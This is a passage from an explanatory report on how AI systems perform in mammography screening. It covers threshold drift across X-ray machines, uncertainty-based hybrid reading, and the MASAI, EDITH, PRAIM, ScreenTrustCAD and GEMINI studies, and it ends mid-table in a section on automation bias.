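Service 1 then just met the recall target on these rounded figures. Service 2 missed it by a wide margin, with the AI's recall rate still 5.3 points above the first reader's. One adjustment was not enough at Service 2, even though the team had used recent local data to choose the new threshold.

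The researchers could not wait for cancer outcomes, so they used recall rates, which are available almost immediately but cannot show whether the extra women flagged have cancer. Three months of follow-up later identified 73 cancers across both services, far too few to tell whether the higher thresholds had made the AI miss more. The AI's ranking seemed as accurate in silent running as on the stored images. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both when the team counted only cancers found soon after the screen.

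Kelly and colleagues attribute the high initial rates to distribution shift, a change in images, patients or practice that makes a system behave differently from when it was set up. By their count, eight years separated the data used to set the thresholds from the live test. In that time, services had introduced newer machines such as the Selenia Dimensions. Readers had also become more specific, especially at service 2, which would widen the gap between reader and AI even if the AI's own rate stayed the same. The mix of women differed too, and cancer was more common in the period after the adjustment than before it. The study does not establish how much each cause contributed. Kelly and colleagues expect that changing the threshold can correct moderate drift, but that a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining the model.

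Silent running also exposed problems that no test on stored images would have found. The national screening software could not automatically store the AI's results, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI did not provide. The team interviewed staff about their daily work and found that eight of nine services still relied on paper to move examinations from one reader to the next. Staff valued the paper as a check that women got the right results, but an AI system cannot handle or sign a worksheet. A service would have to solve this before it could reliably record the AI's conclusions.

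### Why the date of the change matters

Suppose that an auditor later receives the results from service 1 without the date on which its threshold changed. The auditor can only combine the two periods:

- Initial threshold: 1,358 × 11.3% ≈ 153 women flagged
- Adjusted threshold: 1,862 × 6.7% ≈ 125 women flagged
- Combined: 278 / 3,220 ≈ 8.6%

The 8.6% rate combines the periods before and after the team changed the threshold, so it depends on how many women attended in each. It is lower than the rate at the initial threshold and higher than the rate at the adjusted one. If the team had made the change two weeks later, the combined rate would have been higher with the same software and thresholds.

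The combined rate would also mislead the auditor about the current threshold, under which the AI met the two-point target. The first reader's recall rate over both periods was about 4.3%, so the AI would appear to be 4.3 points above it and to have missed the target, because the combined rate includes the much larger gap under the initial threshold. The auditor might then ask the service to raise the threshold again, which would reduce recalls but could also lead to missed cancers.

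An inaccurate date causes a similar error. If the record placed the change 400 examinations too early, the auditor would count those 400 women under the adjusted threshold when the initial one had applied. The rate for the adjusted threshold would appear to be about 7.5% instead of 6.7%, and the service would again seem to have missed its target. A busy service may do 400 examinations in only a few days, so a record that gives just the month of a change is not precise enough.

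Researchers can separate the effect of the threshold from other changes if they keep the scores as well as the flags. Kelly and colleagues used the scores to plot what the initial threshold would have done in the later weeks. The first reader's recall rate at service 1 rose from 3.8% to 4.7% between the periods, which suggests that the women or the reading had also changed. Comparing 11.3% with 6.7% directly would mix any such change with the effect of the new threshold.

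### Separate thresholds for each machine

The Scottish and London results suggest that each type of machine may need its own threshold. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, using 22,673 stored examinations from six screening sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The sites used machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. iCAD's ProFound AI scored each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers assumed that every woman it flagged would be recalled.

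The median score was 10 on images from Siemens machines, 8 on those from GE machines and 3 on those from Philips machines. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women. A threshold of 23 for all three machines therefore flagged 23.5% of examinations on Siemens machines and 5.0% on Philips machines.

| Machine | Threshold for that machine | Flagged with common threshold of 23 | Flagged with own threshold | Screen-detected cancers missed, common threshold | Screen-detected cancers missed, own threshold |
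|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5% | 12.9% | 2 of 62 | 4 of 62 |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 12 of 33 | 8 of 33 |
| GE | 30 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All | | 18.6% | 12.7% | 16 of 115 | 14 of 115 |

With separate thresholds, the AI flagged almost a third fewer examinations and missed two fewer cancers overall. But it was still not safe to use alone on Philips images, where its sensitivity was 77.1% even with a separate threshold, compared with 94.3% for the programme's usual double reading. Changing a threshold cannot correct a poor ranking of examinations, and the researchers suggest that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some machines.

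The company said it had trained the software mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the poor results on Philips images. The researchers' method of choosing thresholds may also have contributed. They used the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. On Philips images, this produced a specificity of 92.0%, higher than on the other machines. A lower threshold might have caught some of the eight missed cancers, but with more flags. The women screened on Philips machines had only 35 cancers, including interval cancers, so it is hard to say how much a different threshold would have helped.

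The index also implies a judgement about how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable to find one more cancer. In the whole Swiss sample, one percentage point of sensitivity represented about 1.3 cancers, and one point of specificity about 225 women without cancer. Giving the two measures equal weight therefore means accepting around 170 unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer found. A programme might consider this reasonable, but if a formula sets the threshold, the programme can adopt that trade-off without discussing it.

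Even the lower number of flags would have created more work, because the AI with separate thresholds flagged twice as many examinations as the 6.3% that the programme discussed at consensus conferences. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to divide the sample, so they set and tested each threshold on the same examinations, which tends to make thresholds look better than they would on new women. The follow-up included interval cancers from only the first year after screening.

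Separate thresholds create another problem if readers see the scores. The median score for screen-detected cancers was 28 on Philips images and 75 on Siemens images. A radiologist who has learned to treat 28 as reassuring on one machine could wrongly dismiss a cancer on another. The researchers raise this risk but could not test it, because no reader used the scores. Neither the programme nor its radiologists had known beforehand about the differences between machines, although the AI was licensed for all three.

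### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

An AI system whose performance varies this much could be limited to deciding only some examinations alone. An earlier Norwegian simulation, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, explored this with 122,969 stored examinations scored from 1 to 10. If the AI cleared all women with scores of 1 to 5 and two people read the rest, human reading fell by half and the share of women with a screen-detected cancer fell only from 0.61% to 0.60%. If it cleared everyone with a score below 10, the share fell to 0.53%, or roughly 100 fewer cancers found in the whole sample.

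Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands made a stronger case in 2025 by also measuring how certain the AI was. The Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the simulation. The team used 41,469 stored examinations from Utrecht, choosing thresholds on half of the data and testing them on the other half. The AI gave each examination one score for the probability of cancer and another for uncertainty. If the uncertainty was above its threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual; otherwise, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman.

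The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the AI's estimate for the most suspicious region. For a probability *p*, entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It peaks at 1 when the AI gives a region a 50% chance of being cancer, and falls to about 0.08 when the chance is 1% or 99%. The AI would hand over examinations where its estimate was close to 50% and keep those where it was clearly high or low.

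The hybrid arrangement left 61.9% of examinations to radiologists and 38.1% to the AI. The arrangement recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for ordinary double reading. Some press reports have wrongly printed these rates as percentages. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, the AI would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000 if it had decided every examination at a threshold that found about as many cancers.

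The uncertainty measure identified examinations on which the AI was more reliable. The AI's AUC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. The team also tried a simpler division in which the AI cleared the examinations with the lowest scores and radiologists read the rest. Radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of examinations to match double reading this way. Comparing the two approaches somewhat overstates the value of measuring uncertainty, because the simpler one never allowed the AI to recall anyone on its own.

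In the test half, the hybrid arrangement missed only one screen-detected cancer through a confident mistake by the AI. The woman was 52 and had an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. One radiologist had judged her mammogram normal, the other had found it suspicious, and arbitration had led to her recall. One such miss is encouraging but too few to give a reliable rate. If the true average were five in a sample of this size, one or none would still occur by chance about 4% of the time.

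The AI's uncertainty figure covers how the system classifies the suspicious regions it finds, but not whether it has missed any. A cancer that the AI overlooks completely adds nothing to the uncertainty, so the examination may look like a confident normal result.

All the images came from one screening unit and one make of machine, and the most recent were from 2018. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a health care news outlet, that the numbers probably would not apply directly to other countries, although she expected the method to be useful elsewhere. The Scottish and Swiss results suggest that a machine upgrade that raised scores could lead the AI to recall many healthy women without any radiologist seeing their images. On a machine that produced unusually low scores, the AI might confidently clear women with cancer. The simulation did not test whether the uncertainty figure would rise in either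 case and send the examinations to people.

A simulation also cannot establish how radiologists would work under the new arrangement. Their decisions in the Dutch data came from years when they read every examination. In the hybrid arrangement, they would see a higher proportion of dense breasts, which are harder to read, and would know that the AI had been uncertain about each case. They might recall more women as a result, or become less attentive to the AI's mistakes. The remaining examinations might also take longer to read, so reading 38% fewer of them could save less than 38% of the reading time. Verboom called for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure the time saved.

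In this simulation, the AI would have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom acknowledged that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and said it might be more acceptable for radiologists to review the mammograms that the AI flagged for recall. The paper's conclusion, quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, similarly suggests that AI alone should read only examinations with low scores and high certainty. A radiologist could then prevent an unnecessary recall, but nobody would look at the images of women the AI had cleared.

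## Prospective studies in live screening

In a prospective study, readers use the AI on women attending screening, and researchers follow what happens to those women, so the results include how readers respond to the AI. Studies in Sweden, Germany and Scotland have reported results, and a much larger British trial began recruiting in November 2026.

### MASAI: one reader or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI, in which the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. About 90% of examinations in the AI group went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of unnecessary diagnosis and follow-up. Radiologists decided on recall in both groups.

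*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The rates of cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in the 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
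| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase, since most women in the AI group no longer had a second reader. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the AI arrangement would pass if the researchers could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the rate with double reading.

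The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI arrangement might have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. The AI arrangement passed the test narrowly.

The ratio of 0.88 may reflect a real reduction of about 12% in interval cancers, but the trial was too small to establish it. Some coverage nonetheless reported the reduction as a finding. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), for instance, lists it among the trial's achievements. With about 53,000 women in each group, the two rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference of 11. If the AI arrangement had no effect, chance would still produce a difference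 at least this large about 41% of the time. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer that were over two centimetres or had spread beyond the breast tissue around them (38 versus 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

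The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031. The figures follow from the two cancer rates in the table:

- Reading with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%
- Double reading: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74.0%, or 73.8% before rounding
- Reading with AI, if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) ≈ 78.4%

About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and would have occurred even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group.

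The two kinds of cancer together came to 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers similar in both groups, so most of the surplus probably consists of cancers that double reading would have found at a later screen, or that would never have made the woman ill. Finding the latter is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The European panel thinks finding most of the additional cancers was a benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds will provide a better test of that view.

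MASAI is good evidence for its arrangement as a whole, which reduced the number of readings by 44%, but the trial cannot separate the effects of the parts. Radiologists in the AI group had the score, the marks on the images and the instruction to recall most women with the highest scores. Any of these could have led to the detection of the extra cancers, as could readers paying more attention to a small group of high-risk examinations.

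### EDITH: three arms in the NHS

EDITH will test two ways of using AI against ordinary double reading. Its planned sample is 660,000 women at about 30 British centres, and Cambridge was the first to recruit, as NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced. The trial assigns whole clinic days at random, so all women screened at a centre on the same day are in the same arm. Women are included unless they opt out.

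In the trial's explanation for the public, the AI in one AI arm looks for cancers that an expert may have missed. The aims in the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describe the same arm as "replacing the second reader with AI". The other AI arm uses triage, as MASAI did. Disagreements and all examinations with a very high AI score go to arbitration.

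The number of people behind a normal result depends on the arm and on what the AI finds.

| Arm | What happens | People behind a normal result |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Both experts see nothing suspicious | Two |
| AI after the expert | The expert and the AI see nothing suspicious | One |
| AI after the expert | They disagree, and arbitration clears the woman | At least two |
| AI before the experts | Low likelihood, and the expert sees nothing suspicious | One |
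| AI before the experts | High likelihood, and both experts see nothing suspicious | Two |
| Either AI arm | The AI cannot process the images | At least two |

The two AI arms would together include about 440,000 women. Most women screened get a normal result, so more than 200,000 results in the trial will probably each depend on one human reader.

The University of Warwick's information sheet says that at least two human experts will make "final decisions about cancer detection". Two pages later, it says that at least one expert will read the mammograms of women in the AI arms. Both statements can be true only if returning a woman to routine screening is not a decision about cancer detection, but a woman reading the sheet would reasonably think that it is. The first statement may not hold for every recall either, because when one expert and the AI agree on a recall, the registry entry requires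 arbitration only if the score is very high.

NHS England says that the trial will test whether most images need only one specialist. It quotes Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, as saying that NHS staff will still make all clinical decisions. Both statements are accurate when one person and the AI agree on a result. The reason for using fewer readers is a shortage of staff. By 2030, over 20% of the people who work in breast radiology are due to have retired, the president of the Royal College of Radiologists says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*.

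EDITH's researchers consider one additional cancer found per 1,000 women a meaningful improvement, a figure they took from MASAI. They will accept at most two additional recalls per 1,000. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that recall rates in MASAI's interim analysis of 80,033 women were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. That is about two additional recalls per 1,000, so an AI arm in EDITH with the same difference would be unlikely to pass.

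The first analysis will report how many cancers each arm found and how many women each arm recalled, but it will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers. Cancers that a single reader and the AI missed will emerge only over the following three years or so. A programme under pressure to save staff time might be tempted to act on the early results.

Each centre uses one AI tool, allocated at random. NHS England says the team has tested four systems for accuracy. If all four are used equally, each will run at only seven or eight centres, and an apparent difference between two tools could easily be due to differences between their centres. The team will therefore also run the competing systems on stored mammograms from the trial, to find out which works best with each make of X-ray machine. This will be a fairer comparison of the tools, but it will not include how readers respond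 to them.

EDITH is also unusually well placed to study record-keeping. One of its aims is to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout. Its researchers plan to relate readers' behaviour to the AI vendor, the AI threshold, the reader's experience and the time spent on the task. The ISRCTN entry lists these as examples and does not mention the software version, which the researchers would also need if a vendor updated its system during recruitment.

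The company that runs the AI's cloud service may keep patients' information for at most 30 days, while the universities will keep study data for twenty years. Anything an auditor might need about an individual reading must therefore reach the study database within those 30 days.

### PRAIM: readers chose when to use the AI

The German study PRAIM was larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. The software scored every examination, and radiologists at 12 sites chose for each one whether to report it in a viewer with AI or in their usual viewer. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for the software's maker, Vara, analysed data from 260,739 women in that group and 201,079 in the control group. For well over half of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used the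 AI viewer.

The choice of viewer depended partly on the AI's assessment. The list of waiting examinations showed which ones the software had classified as normal, and some radiologists read these quickly in the AI viewer before moving to their usual viewer for the rest. They had practical reasons to switch, since the AI viewer initially lacked a way to enlarge all four images together, and marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another at the consensus conference.

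The control group therefore received more of the suspicious examinations. The software had tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in the AI group but only 53.3% in the control group. The researchers learned about this habit during the study and had to replace their original analysis plan.

In their new method, the researchers first estimated each examination's propensity score, which is the probability that it would be read with AI, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it normal. They then used overlap weighting, which weights each examination by the probability that it would have ended up in the other group.

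For example, if a pair of radiologists uses the AI for 90 of 100 similar examinations, each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9. For the same number of examinations, a pair that uses the AI half the time contributes a total weight of 25 to each group, and a pair that always uses it contributes nothing. The result therefore mostly describes radiologists who read some examinations with the AI and some without it.

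| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment also changed the difference in recalls from about six more per 1,000 with AI to about one fewer. Sorting by the normal tag cannot explain the higher unadjusted recall rate, because it put fewer suspicious examinations in the AI group. Radiologists who recalled more women were probably also more likely to use the AI.

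This conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment, so it is weaker than one from a randomised trial. The researchers tested their method in several ways, including a placebo analysis that should have found no effect. It found a difference of 0.8%, with an interval of −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough that a bias of around 10%, more than half of the reported improvement, could remain. The method also cannot correct for choices based on factors it left out, such as a radiologist's first impression of the images.

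More than half of the additional cancers were early cancers confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in this study than in MASAI, and the study did not yet have the data on interval cancers that might show a benefit.

PRAIM also recorded what radiologists did with the AI's alerts. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. In 2,233 of these, a radiologist judged the images normal and the software then displayed the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have found some of them independently.

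Nobody knows yet how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer. If very few did, the rejections spared more than a thousand women a discussion and possibly a recall, but if many did, the freedom to reject alerts did harm. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

Radiologists could also overrule a normal tag. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged normal, and 20 of these women had cancer, or about one in 95.

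There were 25 such cancers in the control group, even though it had fewer examinations with a normal tag. That is 2.3 per 10,000 tagged examinations, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. Radiologists may have looked less carefully after seeing the tag, since their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. But the numbers are small, and a radiologist who noticed something suspicious might have switched to the other viewer, moving the cancer into the control group.

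### ScreenTrustCAD: what a panel did with the AI's flags

In ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and the AI assessed each of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. The radiologists did not see the AI's result when they read the images. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus conference. Radiologists at the conference discussed about 5,500 examinations and recalled 1,348 women.

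Karin Dembrower and colleagues later compared the panel's decisions according to who had flagged the examination. The table uses their percentages as given in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and its last column is the product of the other two.

| Flagged by | Recalled by the panel | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
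| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

*AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, in Diagnostic Imaging, reports the share recalled after a flag from one radiologist as 14.8%, but its own count, 263 of 1,858, works out to 14.2%.

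The panel was about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet it found 9 cancers among the 263 women it recalled from the first group, and 19 among the 86 from the second. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panel relied less on the AI than on a colleague, which could mean the study underestimated what the AI could contribute.

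Part of the difference could arise even if the panel judged every examination correctly, because a panel that recalls only the most convincing 4.6% of the AI's flags will tend to find cancer in a high share of them. The 22% therefore cannot be applied to the 1,800 women whose AI flags the panel dismissed. The researchers also acknowledge that cancers flagged only by the AI may be harder for a radiologist to see. As in Germany, follow-up for interval cancers is needed to tell how many dismissals were wrong.

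The panel recalled 360 of the 629 women whose examinations both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and found cancer in nine of those recalled, or one in 40. A panel that gave more weight to the AI's negative result could have avoided many of these recalls, but it could also have missed up to nine cancers.

### GEMINI: one live arrangement and sixteen simulated ones

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, returned to NHS Grampian, the Scottish service in the earlier study of Mia. Their new study, GEMINI, assessed 17 ways of using a newer version of the software on 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. Its main result is a rise of 10.4% in cancers found with up to 31% less reading work, but the service did not actually save that work.

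According to the evaluation plan published with *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, only one arrangement affected patients. Every woman first had ordinary double reading, with arbitration if the readers disagreed, and none of these readers saw the result from Mia, the AI system. If they decided against recall but Mia had flagged the images, two or three senior readers reviewed them with the suspicious areas outlined. The other 16 arrangements were simulated from the same readings.

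Mia flagged 1,345 examinations that the readers had not recalled. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. In four of the 11 cases, arbitrators had already discussed the images and decided against recall, and the AI's marks led the senior readers to reverse that decision.

The senior readers dismissed the remaining 1,290 flags. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the examinations they reviewed. In just over half of the dismissals, comparison with earlier mammograms, which Mia had not used, showed no notable change. De Vries and colleagues take the speed of review as a sign that experienced readers could readily override the AI. It shows that they were willing to override it, but the three-year follow-up needed to check their judgement is not yet available.

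The simulations tested whether Mia could also replace the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman should not be recalled. This saves reading time and reduces recalls, because the second reader can no longer question those examinations. The effect depends on the threshold. The study used four settings, from 1 (fewest women flagged) to 4 (most flagged).

| Use of the AI | Setting | Change in cancers found | Change in women recalled |
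|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check, simulated | 1 | +9.4% | +9.3% |
| Extra check, live | 2 | +10.4% | +11.3% |
| Replaces some second reads, simulated | 2 | −0.9% | −14.8% |
| Replaces some second reads, simulated | 3 | 0% | −12.2% |
| Replaces some second reads, simulated | 4 | 0% | −5.2% |
| Both uses combined | 3 for second reads, 2 for the check | +10.4% | −0.8% |
| Both uses combined | 4 for second reads, 2 for the check | +10.4% | +6.2% |

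Ordinary reading found 106 cancers, so a 0.9% change is one woman. In the extra check, moving from setting 1 to setting 2 found one more cancer but raised the number of examinations to review from 896 to 1,345 and recalls from 45 to 55. The two combined arrangements found the same cancers, but one left recalls almost unchanged and the other increased them by 6.2%. A service that recorded only "Mia, version 3" could not tell these arrangements apart.

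The researchers had chosen the combination of settings 3 and 2 in advance as their main test. The 31% saving in reading work assumes that one person reviews each extra flag. It falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three, and the live study used two or three. The simulation also assumes that the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that a second person might never see the images.

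The service paused changes to its X-ray machines because an earlier upgrade had roughly tripled Mia's recall rate, so conditions were more controlled than usual. The vendor recommended new thresholds before the study, but there was not enough time to set and approve them, so the team kept the thresholds based on older images. Mia flagged 14.6% of women at setting 2, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study.

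An IT fault also stopped the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia. The team noticed the fault and left these women out of the analysis. In routine use, a database that stored only the AI's flags would not distinguish them from women whom the AI had cleared.

### No arm without human decisions

None of the five studies had a group in which the AI alone decided who would be recalled.

| Study | How the comparison was made | Fewest people behind a normal result | Interval cancers reported |
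|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Random assignment of women | One | Yes |
| EDITH | Random assignment of clinic days | One | Recruiting |
| PRAIM | Radiologists' choice, with adjustment | Two | No |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Same women, read by people and AI | Two | No |
| GEMINI | Same women, some arrangements simulated | Two | No |

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every woman's images and a panel decided which of the flagged women to recall, even for the result reported as "AI alone". Researchers calculated that result by counting only the examinations flagged by the AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, close enough to count as non-inferior.

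The same review pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study to estimate how AI affects cancer detection. The ratio was 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55), but the reviewers advised against using it because the studies addressed different questions. MASAI removed the second reader for most women, ScreenTrustCAD considered replacing one of two readers, and the Korean study gave AI support to readers who already worked alone. The pooled ratio therefore does not describe any arrangement that a programme could adopt.

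The evidence therefore supports particular combinations of people and AI, of which MASAI's is by far the best tested. It cannot show how much the human decision adds, because researchers would have to compare the same AI with and without the person.

The number of times people overruled the AI only partly shows the value of their control over recall. In GEMINI, ordinary reading led to the recall of about 490 women. If the service had also recalled everyone Mia flagged in the extra check, the total would have been about 1,835, or 17% of those screened. The senior readers kept the recall rate at 5%, which clearly benefited the women they spared. But any cancers among the 1,290 flags they dismissed would count against that benefit, and a service that let the AI decide alone would set a higher threshold anyway.

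A direct test could randomly assign women with very low AI scores to one human reader or none, but it would need to be very large. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 7,700. At that rate, human readers in a trial the size of MASAI would find only about seven cancers, even if every woman were in that low-risk group.

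## Experiments on how clinicians use AI advice

Reader experiments estimate how AI advice affects readers' decisions. Researchers ask readers to assess old mammograms with known outcomes, and give them AI advice that is sometimes wrong. They then compare these answers with the same readers' answers without AI, or with their answers where the advice was right. Live screening studies count how often readers accept AI advice, but they cannot show what the same reader would have decided about the same images without it.

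These experiments are much less realistic than a trial. Half of the women in one Dutch test set had breast cancer, compared with about six in every 1,000 in real screening. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. The AI is also wrong unusually often. In one British experiment it was wrong on 28 of 60 cases, which might make readers warier than they would be after months of good advice. The readers' decisions also don't affect any patients, so they may take less care, or recall more women because no clinic has to see them.

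### Arbitration in the AIMS programme

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the work of Kelly and colleagues on Google's system, reports the largest experiment, which tested what arbitrators would decide. It used images from 50,000 women at two London centres, a nearly ordinary screening population. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained, of whom 723 had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

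Every woman was in both arms of the study. The human arm started from the recall decisions that two readers had made at the time, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Wherever a centre's rules required arbitration, two of 22 experienced readers reviewed the images and decided together. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every proposed recall. The arbitrators first examined the current and earlier mammograms. They then saw the first reader's notes and, in the AI arm, the boxes that the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score.

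The table shows how many cancers at least one reader or the AI had flagged before arbitration, and how many the arm would have recalled afterwards. The counts come from the percentages Warren and colleagues report.

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
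| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more cancers than the human arm, but after arbitration the difference was nine. Sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). This met the study's criterion, which allowed sensitivity in the AI arm to be up to five points lower, but the experiment did not show that using AI would find cancers earlier.

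The recall rate was 3.9% with AI and 4.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. At centre 1 the fall was larger, from 4.3% to 3.7%, and unlikely to be due to chance. That centre had never required arbitration when both readers agreed on a recall. Replacing one reader with the AI produced more disagreements, which raised arbitrations from 891 to 2,158 and gave arbitrators more chances to dismiss a recall. At centre 2, which already arbitrated every proposed recall, arbitrations rose by only 22% and the recall rate hardly changed. The same software can therefore affect recalls differently depending on a centre's arbitration rule.

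The AI wrongly flagged 3,124 examinations of women without cancer. Arbitrators rejected 2,307 of these flags (74%) and accepted 817. The AI may not have been the reason for all 817 acceptances, since the first reader had also suspected cancer in some of these women.

Arbitrators also rejected 93 correct flags, of which 13 were for cancers that the programme had found at the time, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next screen. Warren and colleagues do not state the total number of correct flags, but the shares of women with at least one AI box imply about 332 for cancers found at the screen and 105 for later cancers. On that estimate, arbitrators rejected about 4% of the correct flags for cancers found at the screen and 76% of those for later cancers, almost the same as the 74% of wrong flags they rejected. This suggests that arbitrators could not tell an early sign of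 a later cancer from a false alarm.

The arbitrators often had good reason to be unconvinced. Independent experts had marked where the cancer was, or would later appear, for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had boxed only the cancer in 24 of these women, the cancer and other areas in 20, and one cancer but not another in four women who had several. In the remaining 36 it had boxed the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right that the boxed area was not cancer, even though the woman had cancer. Earlier mammograms probably also contributed to their doubts. These were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all arbitrations in the AI arm, and an area that has not changed in three years looks harmless. The AI did not use earlier images, and readers knew this.

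Some of the cancers were lost for reasons unrelated to AI. In the human arm, arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the original programme had recalled. The images and the two human opinions were the same as in the original programme, but different people made the decision. Unfamiliarity with AI may also have mattered, because only one of the 22 arbitrators had used it before. Of the 21 who answered a survey at the end, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options.

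### Following wrong advice

Before AIMS, most experiments looked for the opposite error, automation bias. Of these, later studies usually cite *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

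| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
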